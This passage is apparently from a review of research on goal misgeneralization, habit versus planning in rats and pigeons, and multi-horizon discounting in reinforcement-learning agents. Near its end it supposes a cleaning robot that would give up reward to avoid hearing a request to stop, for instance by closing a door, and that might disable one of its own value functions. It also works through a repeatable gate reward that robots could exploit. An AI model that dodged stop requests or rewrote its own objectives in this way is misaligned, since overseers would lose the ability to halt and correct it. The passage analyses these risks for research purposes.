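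The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting a single number in one channel to 5.5, which often made it walk to the matching part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. This worked best for places near the agent's usual route to the corner. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the agent took each correct step towards the chosen square with an average probability of about 0.65, or about 0.70 when the researchers edited all 11 channels. Real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than either edit, so the network must have other ways to track cheese.

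A second kind of edit changed the whole layer. Mini and colleagues recorded how the layer's numbers changed when they added cheese to a maze, then subtracted that change while the agent was moving. Across 100 mazes, this made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese. Adding the change had no effect. With a similar edit for the corner, adding the change made the agent more likely to head there, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to. In the example they show, using both edits together produced both effects.

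### Two goals or one muddled goal

A single fixed rule can produce choices that depend on context. Suppose the network scored the route to the corner at 4 and the route to cheese d steps away at 10 × 0.8ᵈ. The agent would go for cheese four steps away, which scores about 4.1, but would go to the corner if the cheese were five steps away, where it scores about 3.3. The statistical model's success does not rule out an ordinary trade-off of this kind.

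The edits are better evidence for two goals, because each affected mainly one tendency. Making the agent less likely to turn towards the cheese makes its other actions more likely, so that result alone would be weak evidence. But in one maze, the corner edit also sent the agent all the way into the corner, instead of stopping short as before. One muddled goal also would not easily produce opposite patterns for adding and subtracting the two edits. The network probably has at least partly separate mechanisms for approaching the cheese and the corner.

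It is less clear whether the cheese edit changes a goal or only the network's information about the maze. Subtracting it usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and an edit from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. The edited agent may therefore have stopped detecting the cheese while its goals stayed the same.

A follow-up experiment suggests that different goals can share the same channels. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a PPO agent trained on Heist, the game that Langosco and colleagues adapted for keys and chests. The agent had to collect up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red) and open the matching locks before it could reach a gem. In a test maze without locks, the agent could have gone straight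 to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time.

The same channels in this network responded to all the keys and the gem, but at different strengths. Adding 4.8 to every number in one layer made the agent take the green key first 94% of the time, while subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first 52% of the time. Strongly negative values marked the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit, and they faded as it collected each item. When the researchers set these values to zero in three arms of a four-armed maze, the agent always went to the remaining arm.

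Looking for one channel per goal would have missed this arrangement. The large additions pushed the network into states it does not normally enter, so they may not show how it usually switches targets. Setting values to zero is stronger evidence, because zero is within their normal range. Most of the results come from one saved version of one small network. The agent's preference for the blue key might be part of a single learned sequence, in which case the keys would not be competing.

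### Reading a plan before the agent acts

In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent called DRC, which learns no separate world model but runs several rounds of computation before each move. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict the agent's future moves from its internal activity. One probe predicted, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square. These predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

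The researchers then edited these plans. They made levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. In the agent's plan, they marked the short route as unused and the first move of the long route as planned. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Part of the network edited | Agent's own route | Route of a box |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 56.2% |
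| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 80.6% |

Random edits of a similar size succeeded in 28% to 34% of cases for the agent's own route and in 4% to 32% for a box's route. The plans the probes detect therefore influence what the agent does.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan of a similar network without probes. Of its 96 channels, 59 directly represent future moves and are called path channels. Erasing the memory in these channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing it in the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing the memory in only 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference did not come only from the number of channels.

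The network builds routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Negative values at obstacles travel back along a blocked route and remove its last few steps, which lets another route form. When two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) had already found that the agent sometimes delays an irreversible move, and that its plan changes 60% faster while it moves in a cycle than at other times.

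These routes are competing solutions to the same puzzle, not conflicting objectives, but the method could help find such a conflict. Researchers could train a Sokoban agent with two cues that always coincided, then separate them and see whether the network began planning routes to both before one route suppressed the other. They could tell from the plan where the agent was heading, but not how much value it assigned to each destination.

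The Sokoban network also learned part of a world model without having one built in. Taufeeque and colleagues found that some of its weights encode how each move changes a position. The CoinRun and maze agents may have learned something similar, but neither Langosco and colleagues nor Mini and colleagues tested for it.

### Training on levels that separate the goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few training levels that distinguish between two goals may not be enough to teach the intended one. Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese, which is in the corner in 99% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns about 0.99 on average, and one that always finds the cheese earns 1. If training stops within 0.02 of the best score, it could produce either mouse.

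Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the agent's return. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is highest. For the mouse that ignores the cheese, it would choose levels with the cheese away from the corner, because the mouse's regret in those levels is 1. The agent then has to learn to find the cheese to reduce its regret.

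If training brings the agent's worst-case regret within ε of the minimum, the agent will provably score within ε of the best possible result on any mixture of the available levels. This holds regardless of which false goal the training levels suggested, provided the agent can observe the whole level. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this if levels that reveal the difference between the true and false goals make up a share of ε or less of the training levels.

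The researchers tested this in three grid games: one with cheese usually in a corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. With ordinary training, the agent pursued the wrong goal in the first and third games until about 10% of training levels were revealing. In the second game, 1% was enough to prevent this. Every regret-based method they tried worked in the first game when 1% of levels were revealing. The most advanced method, ACCEL, modifies difficult levels to create new ones. When the researchers gave it the exact best return for each level, it worked in all three games at every share of revealing levels they tried, down to 0.001%.

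In practice, a program usually has to estimate the best return. The general-purpose method estimated this as the highest return the agent had ever achieved in the level. Suppose a level has three chests and ten keys, and the agent has never opened more than one chest. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is 0, although it could have opened two more. In a familiar level, the agent has once opened three chests and now opens 2.5 on average, so its estimated regret is 0.5. The adversary will choose the familiar level, even though the agent has less to learn there. With these estimates, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests.

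The approach also assumes that some of the available levels separate the goals and that the reward in those levels is correct. ACCEL succeeded even when none of the starting levels separated the goals, but only if its modifications could create levels that did. *CoinRun* describes a method called ACE, in which the agent instead continues to learn in the test levels without receiving any reward information, and reports that the agent then pursues the coin correctly.

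An agent could score well on new levels and still have more than one goal. For example, a mouse that finds the cheese in every test might also be more weakly attracted to the corner, which would affect its choice only when the cheese is very far away.

### Repeating the tests in agents with a world model

In Langosco and colleagues' agents, including the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied, the actor and the critic were the only parts that could learn different cues from each other. An agent such as Dreamer or TD-MPC2 also has a reward model, which might learn to predict reward at the end wall instead of at the coin. Its world model might predict that the level will end at the wall even when the coin is elsewhere.

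A mismatch between the reward model and the critic could look like a change of goal. Suppose an agent plans three steps ahead with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Its reward model correctly predicts a reward of 10 for the coin, but its critic assigns value only to being near the wall. The agent is six steps to the left of the wall.

- If the coin is two steps further left, fetching it scores 0.9 × 10 = 9. Walking three steps towards the wall scores 0.729 × 8.1 ≈ 5.9, so the agent takes the coin.
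- If the coin is four steps further left, it lies beyond the planner's horizon. Walking left scores only 0.729 × 4.3 ≈ 3.1, so the agent goes to the wall.

From the outside, this agent would resemble the maze agent, which was more likely to pursue cheese when it was close. The cause would be an estimate disagreement between the reward model and the critic, and a wide spread between its short and long simulations might reveal it. Researchers would therefore need to test each part of the agent as well as its behaviour:

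| Test | What researchers would do | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate the cues | Move the coin away from the wall | Which cue decides the agent's action | Which part of the agent learned that cue |
| Compare the parts | Record the reward model's and critic's scores for the coin and the wall, and compare them with the actor's choices | Whether the parts learned different cues | Whether the difference affects the final choice |
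| Edit a representation | Remove the coin from the critic's input while leaving the world model's prediction unchanged | Whether the critic's information about the coin influences the choice | Whether the edit changed a goal or only information |

A further experiment could test whether one goal leads the agent to weaken another. Researchers could give a maze agent a switch that removes all the cheese but carries a small penalty, and use separate levels to teach it what the switch does. They would then see whether an agent heading for the corner pressed the switch before it came near any cheese. An agent with fixed weights on cheese and the corner would have no reason to accept the penalty. But if its attraction to cheese grew as it approached, an agent that could predict its own detour might press the switch to prevent it. A second switch with the same penalty but no other effect would show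 whether the agent simply tends to press switches.

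## Habit, reflex and planning in animals

The game and maze experiments separated two things that had always occurred together during training. Psychologists do something similar with rats. They teach a rat to work for a food and then make the food less attractive. Rats sometimes keep working for it anyway, which suggests that an animal's brain holds several estimates of value that can favour different actions. *Models of morality*, an article that applies this research to moral judgement, distinguishes three systems:

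- The planning system predicts what each action will lead to and evaluates those outcomes, so it needs a world model.
- The habitual system stores a value for each action in each situation, based on how well that action has worked before. It does not predict any particular outcome.
- The Pavlovian system responds automatically to good and bad things, and to cues that predict them, by approaching or withdrawing. Its name comes from Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs began to salivate at a sound that had regularly come before food.

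Psychologists call the habit and planning systems instrumental because they select actions for their consequences. The Pavlovian system learns what a cue predicts, but its response to the cue is largely inborn.

### Making the food less attractive

Drummond and Niv (2020) describe two older theories that this kind of test can distinguish. Edward Tolman thought that animals learn what their actions produce, so a rat should press a lever less once it no longer wants the food. Edward Thorndike thought that reward strengthens the link between a situation and an action, so the rat should keep pressing as before.

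In a typical test, hungry rats learn to press a lever and then collect a food pellet from a tray. Researchers then lower the food's value, either by letting the rats eat their fill of it or by pairing it with illness. They give the rats the lever again but deliver no food, so the rats cannot learn during the test that pressing now produces something unpleasant.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, discuss an experiment that varied the amount of training. Moderately trained rats pressed less for the devalued food. Extensively trained rats that had learned one action for one food kept pressing for it, much as Thorndike's theory predicts. But those that had learned two actions for two different foods still worked less for the devalued one.

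A stored value can explain the persistent pressing. Suppose a pellet was worth 1 during training and is worth 0 now. The planning system predicts that the lever will produce a pellet, looks up the pellet's new value and gives the lever a value of 0. The habitual system still gives the lever a value of 1, because it stored that number without recording which food it came from.

This is a disagreement between estimates, and experience can correct it. If pressing delivered the devalued pellet and the habitual system learned directly from it with a learning rate of 0.1, the stored value would fall to about 0.35 after ten presses. *Hierarchical Action Control*, a 2019 review, reports that extensively trained rats ignore the devaluation only in tests without food, and presents this as evidence that planning can suppress habits. A falling stored value would also reduce pressing, but more gradually,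 so the speed of the decline could help researchers distinguish the two explanations.

Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex, ignore the food's new value even after only moderate training. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, respond to the new value even after extensive training. The habit and planning systems can apparently each take over when the other is impaired.

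### Control by the more certain system

If the brain has two estimates of an action's value, it needs a rule for arbitrating between them. Daw and colleagues propose that it uses the less uncertain estimate for each action and is then more likely to choose actions with higher values. Uncertainty here means ignorance about the true value. An animal that knows a lever delivers a reward exactly half the time cannot predict whether the next press will be rewarded, but it is not uncertain about the lever's value.

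The two systems make different kinds of errors. The planning system uses data efficiently, because one new fact about an outcome immediately changes the values of all the actions that lead to it, but each step of the search adds error. The habitual system needs no search, but temporal-difference learning passes information back slowly, one step at a time. Both systems allow for changes in the world by gradually discounting old observations, so their value estimates always remain somewhat uncertain.

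The numbers below are invented to show how the rule works. The lever is two steps from the food and the tray is one step away. Each step adds 0.005 to the planning system's variance, the measure of uncertainty.

| Situation | Planning system's variance | Habitual system's variance | System in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, early in training | 0.020 + 0.010 = 0.030 | 0.050 | Planning |
| Lever, after long training | 0.006 + 0.010 = 0.016 | 0.012 | Habitual |
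| Tray, after long training | 0.006 + 0.005 = 0.011 | 0.012 | Planning |
| Lever, after long training with two actions and two foods | 0.010 + 0.010 = 0.020 | 0.025 | Planning |

The last row has higher variances because the rat has divided its experience between more actions. The third row matches another finding, that extensively trained rats still visit the food tray less after devaluation. Daw and colleagues consider the evidence for this finding weaker because the effect was significant only when the researchers combined several groups of rats.

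The rule can favour a confident estimate that is out of date. Suppose that after long training the habitual system values the lever at 0.9, while the planning system, which accounts for the food now being worthless, values it at 0. The rat uses 0.9 because the habitual system has the lower variance, even though that variance ignores the change in the food's value. Daw and colleagues mention an alternative rule that averages the estimates, weighted by their certainty. With these numbers, it would value the lever at about 0.51, so the rat would press less but not stop.

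In this account, the two systems are "pursuing identical rational ends". Daw and colleagues contrast this with economists' theories in which an impulsive system interferes with a rational one. The two systems' value estimates resemble those of a MuZero-style agent that simulates different numbers of steps, with the habitual value corresponding to zero steps. The difference between the estimates could not show which one was wrong, so a brain that followed Daw and colleagues' rule would need a separate estimate of each system's uncertainty.

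Daw and colleagues' simulations reproduced the pattern of results in rats, but these results were already known when they built the model, so a new prediction is a better test. For some actions, a rat adjusts to devaluation only if it has already eaten the food in its less attractive state. The usual explanation is that the planning system has to learn the food's new value. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that the experience makes the planning system more certain and so helps it gain control of behavior. If they are right, rats whose habitual system has been disabled should adjust without this experience.

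### How separate are the systems?

Experiments on people support the idea that control can shift. *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control* (Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that temporarily disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex while people made choices. Disrupting the right side made people rely more on stored values, while disrupting the left impaired planning only in those with low working memory capacity. The result shows that this region affects the balance between the systems, but not that the brain sets the balance by comparing uncertainties. Planning also takes more time and computation than looking up a stored value, as Kool et al. (2018) point out, so a brain might rely on habits even when planning would be slightly more accurate.

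*Hierarchical Action Control* argues that a rat may fail the devaluation test because it does not retrieve the food's new value accurately or cannot turn what it has learned into action. In that case, damage to the planning system would make the rat insensitive to devaluation without giving control to a habit, so researchers would need independent evidence that the habit had become stronger.

*Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a 2013 review, accepts that damage to different areas has different effects but suggests that the habit and planning systems depend on each other in a healthy animal. Daw and colleagues also regarded strict separation as a simplification. They noted that a planner could search part of the way and use a stored value for the rest. MuZero and TD-MPC2 work this way. In this design, the habitual value is one term in the planner's sum, so there are not two complete estimates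 in competition.

### Pigeons that lose food by pecking

The clearest self-defeating behaviour comes from the Pavlovian system. When a small disc lights up shortly before food arrives, pigeons begin to peck the disc, although pecking does not produce the food. In 1969, David Williams and Harriet Williams reported that pigeons kept pecking even when each peck cancelled the food for that trial. Other researchers have reported similar behaviour in rats, rabbits, quail and dogs.

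A simple model shows why the pecking persists. Suppose the food is worth 1, and the pigeon pecks with a probability equal to the value it has learned for the light. If that value is 0.8, the pigeon pecks on 80% of trials and gets food on only 20%, so the value falls. If the value is 0.2, the pigeon gets food on 80% of trials, so the value rises. The value settles at 0.5, and the pigeon loses half its food.

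The light's value is then accurate, since food follows the light half the time, so more data would not stop the pecking. A fixed link between predicting food and pecking turns this correct value into a bad action. The Pavlovian and instrumental systems have the same objective, because both predict the same food, but an instrumental system would value pecking at 0 and waiting at 1, and would always wait.

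Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) argue in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* that most reinforcement learning models of animals miss this problem because they treat Pavlovian learning as prediction only and leave the choice of action to instrumental learning. When Dayan and colleagues added competition between the two, the Pavlovian values caused harmful behaviour in a task like the pigeons' and in a maze.

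In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams gave the same pigeons two kinds of trial. Pecking cancelled the food when the disc was red but had no effect on it when the disc was white, and food came equally often in both. The pigeons were sensitive to the difference, but they did not stop pecking the red disc altogether.

The same researchers report in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon* (1972) that rewarding some pecks differently from others changed how often the birds made long pecks but not short ones. They propose that short pecks come from the pigeon's normal way of feeding, while long pecks depend on their consequences. If so, a pigeon's pecks are a mixture of reflexes and instrumental actions, and counting pecks without measuring their duration would hide this.

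In people, it is less clear that separate brain areas produce the two influences. *Action versus valence in decision making*, a 2014 review, says that conflict with Pavlovian responses makes it harder to learn the right action. But it reports that the same research group's experiments showed no sign of the two controllers occupying separate areas, and it suggests that the influences may be intertwined.

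### Plans that people stop examining

Pavlovian responses can also affect which plans a person considers. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, taught 46 people to move between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two buttons. Each move gained 20 or 140 pence, or lost 20 pence or a larger sum, which was 70, 100 or 140 pence depending on the group. People had to plan two to eight moves, so they had up to 2⁸ = 256 sequences to choose from.

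The researchers suspected that people stopped examining a plan when they reached a large loss, even if a large gain followed. They fitted a model with one probability of stopping after a large loss and another after any other move.

Suppose these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2. One plan loses 70 pence and then gains 140, for a total of 70. Another gains 20 and then loses 20, for a total of 0. The person reaches the second move 40% of the time in the first plan and 80% of the time in the other, so the estimated values are −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14 and 20 + 0.8 × (−20) = 4. The person therefore chooses the worse plan.

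The estimated probability of stopping was higher after large losses in 40 of the 46 people. In the group with losses of 140 pence, stopping cost nothing, because an equally good route always avoided the loss. In the other two groups, stopping cost people money, but they did it just as readily. Huys and colleagues therefore describe it as a reflex rather than a sensible way to save effort.

Fear of losses did not fully explain the results. People gave losses about 1.4 times as much weight as equal gains, but the evidence that they stopped early remained when the model accounted for this. The evidence is indirect, since the researchers inferred what people had considered from the buttons they pressed.

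A second finding more closely resembles the pigeons' behaviour. From one box, people could pay 20 pence to reach another box from which the next move gained 140 pence. When they had at least two moves left, they took this route about 90% of the time. When they had only one move left, going to that box lost 20 pence and going elsewhere gained 20, but they still chose the loss about 40% of the time. Huys and colleagues' best model of people's choices added an attraction to boxes that had led to rewards in the past. It predicted 91% of choices, compared with 77% for a model that searched every plan to the end.

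### Navigating agents with all three systems

*A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (Guidi, Shan and colleagues, 2026) introduced artificial agents deliberately built with this arrangement, and *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) developed the design further. Four simulated robots search a grid of 24 × 36 squares for a radio beacon. The grid contains gates, which lead to places with a clearer signal, and areas without GPS, where a robot's estimate of its position becomes less certain. The mission ends when the robots' combined measurements can locate the beacon accurately enough.

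Each robot learns habitual values by Q-learning. It keeps its planning values in a separate table and trains them by replaying remembered moves. Shan and colleagues' robots replay two moves after each real one. This is a limited form of planning because the robot does not search ahead when it chooses an action.

The robot combines the two values according to how reliable each system has been. If n of a system's N predictions were nearly right, its reliability is

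n(N + 1)/(N − n)

The planning system's weight is its reliability divided by the sum of both systems' reliabilities. Suppose 90 of the planning system's 100 predictions were nearly right, compared with 60 of the habitual system's 100. Their reliabilities are 909 and 151.5, so planning gets a weight of about 86%. If the habitual system improves to 80 out of 100, its reliability rises to 404 and the planning weight falls to about 69%.

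Under this rule, which is based on a model of human choice, the habitual system's reliability depends on how closely its predictions match the rewards received, but the planning system's depends only on whether it predicted the robot's next position. A planning system with an accurate map and outdated rewards would therefore count as reliable.

The robot then adds a Pavlovian bias, which raises the score of any move that enters a gate from a place without a clear signal and lowers the score of any move into an area without GPS. The bias has a fixed weight that the reliability rule does not change.

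Guidi and colleagues compared four designs over 60 runs: habitual learning alone, with the bias, with planning, and with both. Robots with the bias learned to complete the mission far earlier than those with habitual learning alone, and robots with the full design learned fastest. Shan and colleagues found the same ranking in 40 runs, where the full design settled after about 200 training episodes. Robots with the full design also turned away from the areas without GPS sooner, while those with planning but no bias passed along the edge.

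Shan and colleagues found that the planning weight settled at a lower level when the robots had the bias. They explain that the bias kept the robots out of areas where habitual predictions were poor, so the habitual system became more reliable. As in the example above, the planning weight fell although planning had not become any worse.

These tests favour the bias because the cues always meant what the designers intended. Shan and colleagues set a reward of 8 for entering a gate and −8 for entering an area without GPS, and assumed the robots had already learned what the cues predicted. Neither paper tests a misleading cue, such as a gate that leads to a dead end.

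The published formula suggests that such a gate could cause trouble. The bias towards a gate is the absolute value of the robot's learned Pavlovian value for its current position, so it is positive even when that value is negative. Learning can therefore change the strength of the attraction but cannot reverse it. Suppose the combined habitual and planning values are −1 for entering a bad gate and 2 for another move. If the robot has learned a Pavlovian value of −5 for its position, the gate's score becomes −1 + 5 = 4, and the robot will probably enter.

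The gate reward could also encourage robots to treat entering gates as an end in itself. A robot receives 8 each time it enters a gate from a place without a clear signal, with no limit on repetition. With the discount factor of 0.98, stepping in and out forever would be worth 8/(1 − 0.98²) ≈ 202, ignoring other rewards and penalties, while the reward for completing the mission is 100. The trained robots did not do this, perhaps because one robot's delay does not always stop the others from ending the mission.

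### From animals to artificial agents

Engineers could run the devaluation test on any agent that combines planning with stored values. Suppose the cleaning robot's planner looks two steps ahead, and its engineers change the reward model so that cleaning the kitchen is worth nothing. If the kitchen is two steps away, the planner will use the new reward. If it is five steps away, the robot will still head for it because of the critic's old value. The rats behaved similarly when they adjusted their visits to the tray but not their pressing of the more distant lever. By varying the distance, engineers could measure how much a decision depends on the critic.

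Researchers could also look for the early stopping that Huys and colleagues found. In a small task, a computer can evaluate every plan and compare the best one with the agent's choice. An agent that repeatedly missed good plans with an early loss would have a similar weakness, though possibly for a different reason.

The pigeon's pecking is less likely to appear in an agent trained only on reward. Evolution linked the prediction of food to pecking, presumably because pecking at things that signal food usually helps a pigeon eat. A standard critic's predictions don't trigger any such response. If an action cancelled the reward, ordinary Q-learning would lower that action's value and the agent would learn to avoid it. Shan and colleagues' robots have a built-in response because their designers added one.

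For the same reason, the pigeons' behavior gives little support to Byrnes's claim that a single reward function can produce contradictory desires. Their learned prediction conflicts with an inherited response, not with another learned desire. The rats' habits are closer to what he describes. Like Byrnes's habit of putting on his shoes to buy candy, pressing the lever acquired a value of its own, which outlasted the rat's desire for the food. But this can happen without either of the rat's systems acting against the other. If planning suppresses habits, as *Hierarchical Action Control* suggests, it overrides an outdated estimate of the lever's value rather than a rival goal.

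## How long-term values can suppress short-term ones

Value functions that discount the future at different rates can disagree even after they have converged. In contrast, further experience would correct a rat's habit of seeking food it no longer wants. An agent that combines value functions with different discount rates may reverse its preference as a reward gets closer. If it foresees the reversal, it has a reason to act against its own later choice.

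### A preference that changes with distance

Suppose an agent has two value functions for the same rewards, one with a discount factor of 0.5 and one with 0.95, and acts on their average. It can choose between a reward of 6 and a reward of 10 that comes three steps later. The table gives the values when this choice is immediate and when it is still five steps away.

| Discount factor | 6 now | 10 in three steps | 6 in five steps | 10 in eight steps |
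|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.25 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 6 | 8.57 | 4.64 | 6.63 |
| Average | 6 | 4.91 | 2.42 | 3.34 |

The agent takes the 6 when it is within reach, but five steps earlier it prefers to wait for the 10. The short-sighted value function always ranks the 6 higher and the far-sighted one always ranks the 10 higher, but the margins change. When the choice is immediate, the margin is 4.75 for the short-sighted function and 2.57 for the far-sighted one. Five steps earlier, the margins are 0.15 and 1.99.

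In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz showed that exponential discounting, which uses a single γ, is the only consistent rule among those that depend only on the delay (cited in Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019, *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*). Moving two rewards n steps further away multiplies both values by γⁿ, so their order stays the same. With an average of two discount factors, the order can change. It can also change with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its full value, and which fits the choices of people, monkeys, rats and pigeons better than exponential discounting does. For example, many people would take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, but would wait the extra day if the dates were 365 and 366 days away.

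An agent can average discount factors without having conflicting objectives. A discount factor can also represent the chance of surviving each step to collect the reward, and an agent that does not know this chance should average over the possibilities. Suppose the chance is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.95. Surviving five steps raises the probability that it is 0.95 from 50% to 96%. With these new weights, the reward of 10 is worth about 8.3, so the agent waits as it planned. This agent has one objective and is uncertain about its chance of survival. If its equal weights instead expressed two lasting preferences, its objectives would conflict, and surviving would give it no reason to change the weights.

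### Several horizons in machines and brains

Temporal-difference learning multiplies the next state's value by the same discount factor γ at every step, so it does not directly produce hyperbolically discounted values. Fedus and colleagues therefore train a separate set of action values for each of many discount factors and add them up with fixed weights. This works because the average of γᵗ over all discount factors between 0 and 1 is 1/(1 + t), which is a hyperbolic discount.

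In a simple test, an agent chose between paths of different lengths. Longer paths ended in larger rewards, but the agent ran an unknown risk of dying at each step. Values combined across discount factors had an average squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for any single discount factor tested. The agent made only one choice per episode, so the test could not show a preference reversal.

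An agent that acted on the combined values beat the standard agent, Rainbow, on 14 of 19 Atari games. A second version that learned all the values but acted on only one did nearly as well. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from what the network learns by predicting several horizons. Designers can get that benefit without letting every horizon influence the agent's choices.

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) lets the weights vary with the state. A small network sets them and learns by predicting the undiscounted sum of rewards, so the mixture has one training objective even though its parts discount differently. The agent faced three grid tasks in turn. In the last, it had to reach a reward of 36 before the reward disappeared, then collect small rewards worth 4 in total. It learned to get the large reward in all ten runs but collected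 the small ones less reliably. In five runs, the network gave more weight to discount factors that had done worse on their own.

A longer horizon does not always lead to a more patient choice. In another example from Samiei and colleagues, the agent can take an immediate reward of 10 or follow a path with rewards of 0, 50 and −50. With discount factor γ, the path is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is 4.5 at γ = 0.1, 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and 4.5 at γ = 0.9. The path is therefore worth more than the immediate 10 only at intermediate discount factors, while the most short-sighted and most far-sighted value functions both rank the 10 higher.

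Brains also seem to learn at several time horizons. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, recorded dopamine neurons in mice while one of four smells signaled the wait for water, from 0.6 to about 9.4 seconds. As the wait grew, responses fell steeply in some neurons and slowly in others. Each neuron's discount factor correlated across two tasks, which suggests that it is a lasting property of the cell. In rats, *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports the steepest discounting in the dorsolateral striatum, the region that habits seem to depend on.

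These findings do not show that the neurons compete for control. In the model that Masset and colleagues propose, a separate network takes all the values as input and extracts what the task requires, so the values do not drive behaviour directly. For example, a reward of 9 in one step and a reward of 10 in two steps are both worth 8.1 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.5 they are worth 4.5 and 2.5, so an animal that learns values at both discount factors can tell the two rewards apart.

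### Paying to lose an option

Five steps before the choice between 6 and 10, the agent would gain 0.92 by removing the option of 6, because it would then receive a reward worth 3.34 instead of one worth 2.42. It should give up any amount of reward worth less than 0.92 to do so. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don't Let Me Do That!*, describe similar behaviour in people, such as gamblers who set spending limits in advance and savers who put money into accounts with withdrawal penalties.

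The agent gives up reward to precommit only if its value functions predict what it will actually do. Suppose instead that they are egocentric, meaning each is computed as if the agent will follow that function's own preferences. The far-sighted function then values the open choice at 6.63, as if the agent were going to wait, and the average across the two functions is 3.41. Removing the 6 would lower this average to 3.34, so the agent leaves the 6 available and later takes it. Training both value functions on the agent's actual behaviour corrects this mistake, but it also gives the agent its reason to precommit.

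Kurth-Nelson and Redish tested whether simulated learners would precommit. The learner first chose between a state that offered both a small early reward and a large late one, and a second state that offered only the large late one. Of four models, only one learned to choose the second state to avoid the early reward. That model consists of many small learners with different discount factors, a design the researchers introduced in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (2009). *Discounting of reward sequences* disputes that the other models cannot precommit, since a minor adjustment to one of them produced precommitment in unpublished simulations.

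The successful model could learn from experience which state led to a higher combined value, without having to predict its own temptation. An agent with a world model could identify that state before it had ever given in to temptation. Kurth-Nelson and Redish suggest that people may do this when a patient planning system predicts what a habit or Pavlovian reflex will make them choose, though nobody knows how much human precommitment depends on this kind of foresight.

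In their simulations, precommitment also depended on the exact shape of the discounting curve. Two people's choices fitted almost the same hyperbolic curve, but the model used the details of their actual curves to predict that one would favour precommitment and the other would avoid it. An engineer who knew only roughly how an agent discounts the future might therefore be unable to tell whether it would remove its own options.

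### Why suppression tends to run one way

A reader of *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, a post that treats a person's preferences as competing agents, argues that long-term motives tend to win. For example, when someone wakes up too hungover to work, her wish to be productive gives her a reason to stop herself from drinking in future, but her wish to have fun tonight gives her almost no reason to plan ahead to prevent this, because it concerns only tonight.

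The choice between 6 and 10 shows the size of this asymmetry. Ten steps ahead, removing the 6 gains 1.54 under the far-sighted value function and loses 0.005 under the short-sighted one. If the same choice will recur every ten steps forever, starting in five steps, permanently removing the 6 gains about 5 under the far-sighted value function and loses 0.15 under the short-sighted one. A permanent change is therefore much better than a lock that works once.

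The same reader explains that many people nevertheless keep drinking for years because suppressing a motive is difficult, and friends and advertising keep reviving it. In the numerical example, the agent would give up as much as 1.09 to get the 6 back once the choice is immediate, so a lock will not stop it if opening the lock takes less than that.

Long-term values can also begin to support a short-term motive. For example, a person may come to see herself as someone who enjoys parties, or rely on them for her friendships. Suppose taking the reward of 6 also leads to a reward of 4 five steps later. The far-sighted value function then scores taking it at 6 + 0.774 × 4 ≈ 9.1, which is more than the 8.57 for waiting, so the agent no longer has a reason to suppress the short-term motive. The argument and the reply both rest on everyday observation of people, so we cannot infer from them how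 often suppression would succeed in an artificial agent.

Still, the asymmetry could make a carefully balanced reward function fail. Suppose the cleaning robot earns 6 for stopping when somebody asks and 10 for finishing the floor three steps later, and it averages the same two discount factors. It stops when asked. But five steps before it expects the request, it would give up as much as 0.92 in reward to avoid hearing it, perhaps by closing the door. A test that began with the request would not reveal this behavior.

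If the robot could alter its own program, it might disable the short-sighted value function. One motive would then be in control, as Byrnes feared, even though the designers had given both equal weight. The robot would not have this incentive if it acted on a single discount factor. With γ = 0.95 it would ignore the request, which is bad behaviour but easy to detect.

### Protecting a desire from experience

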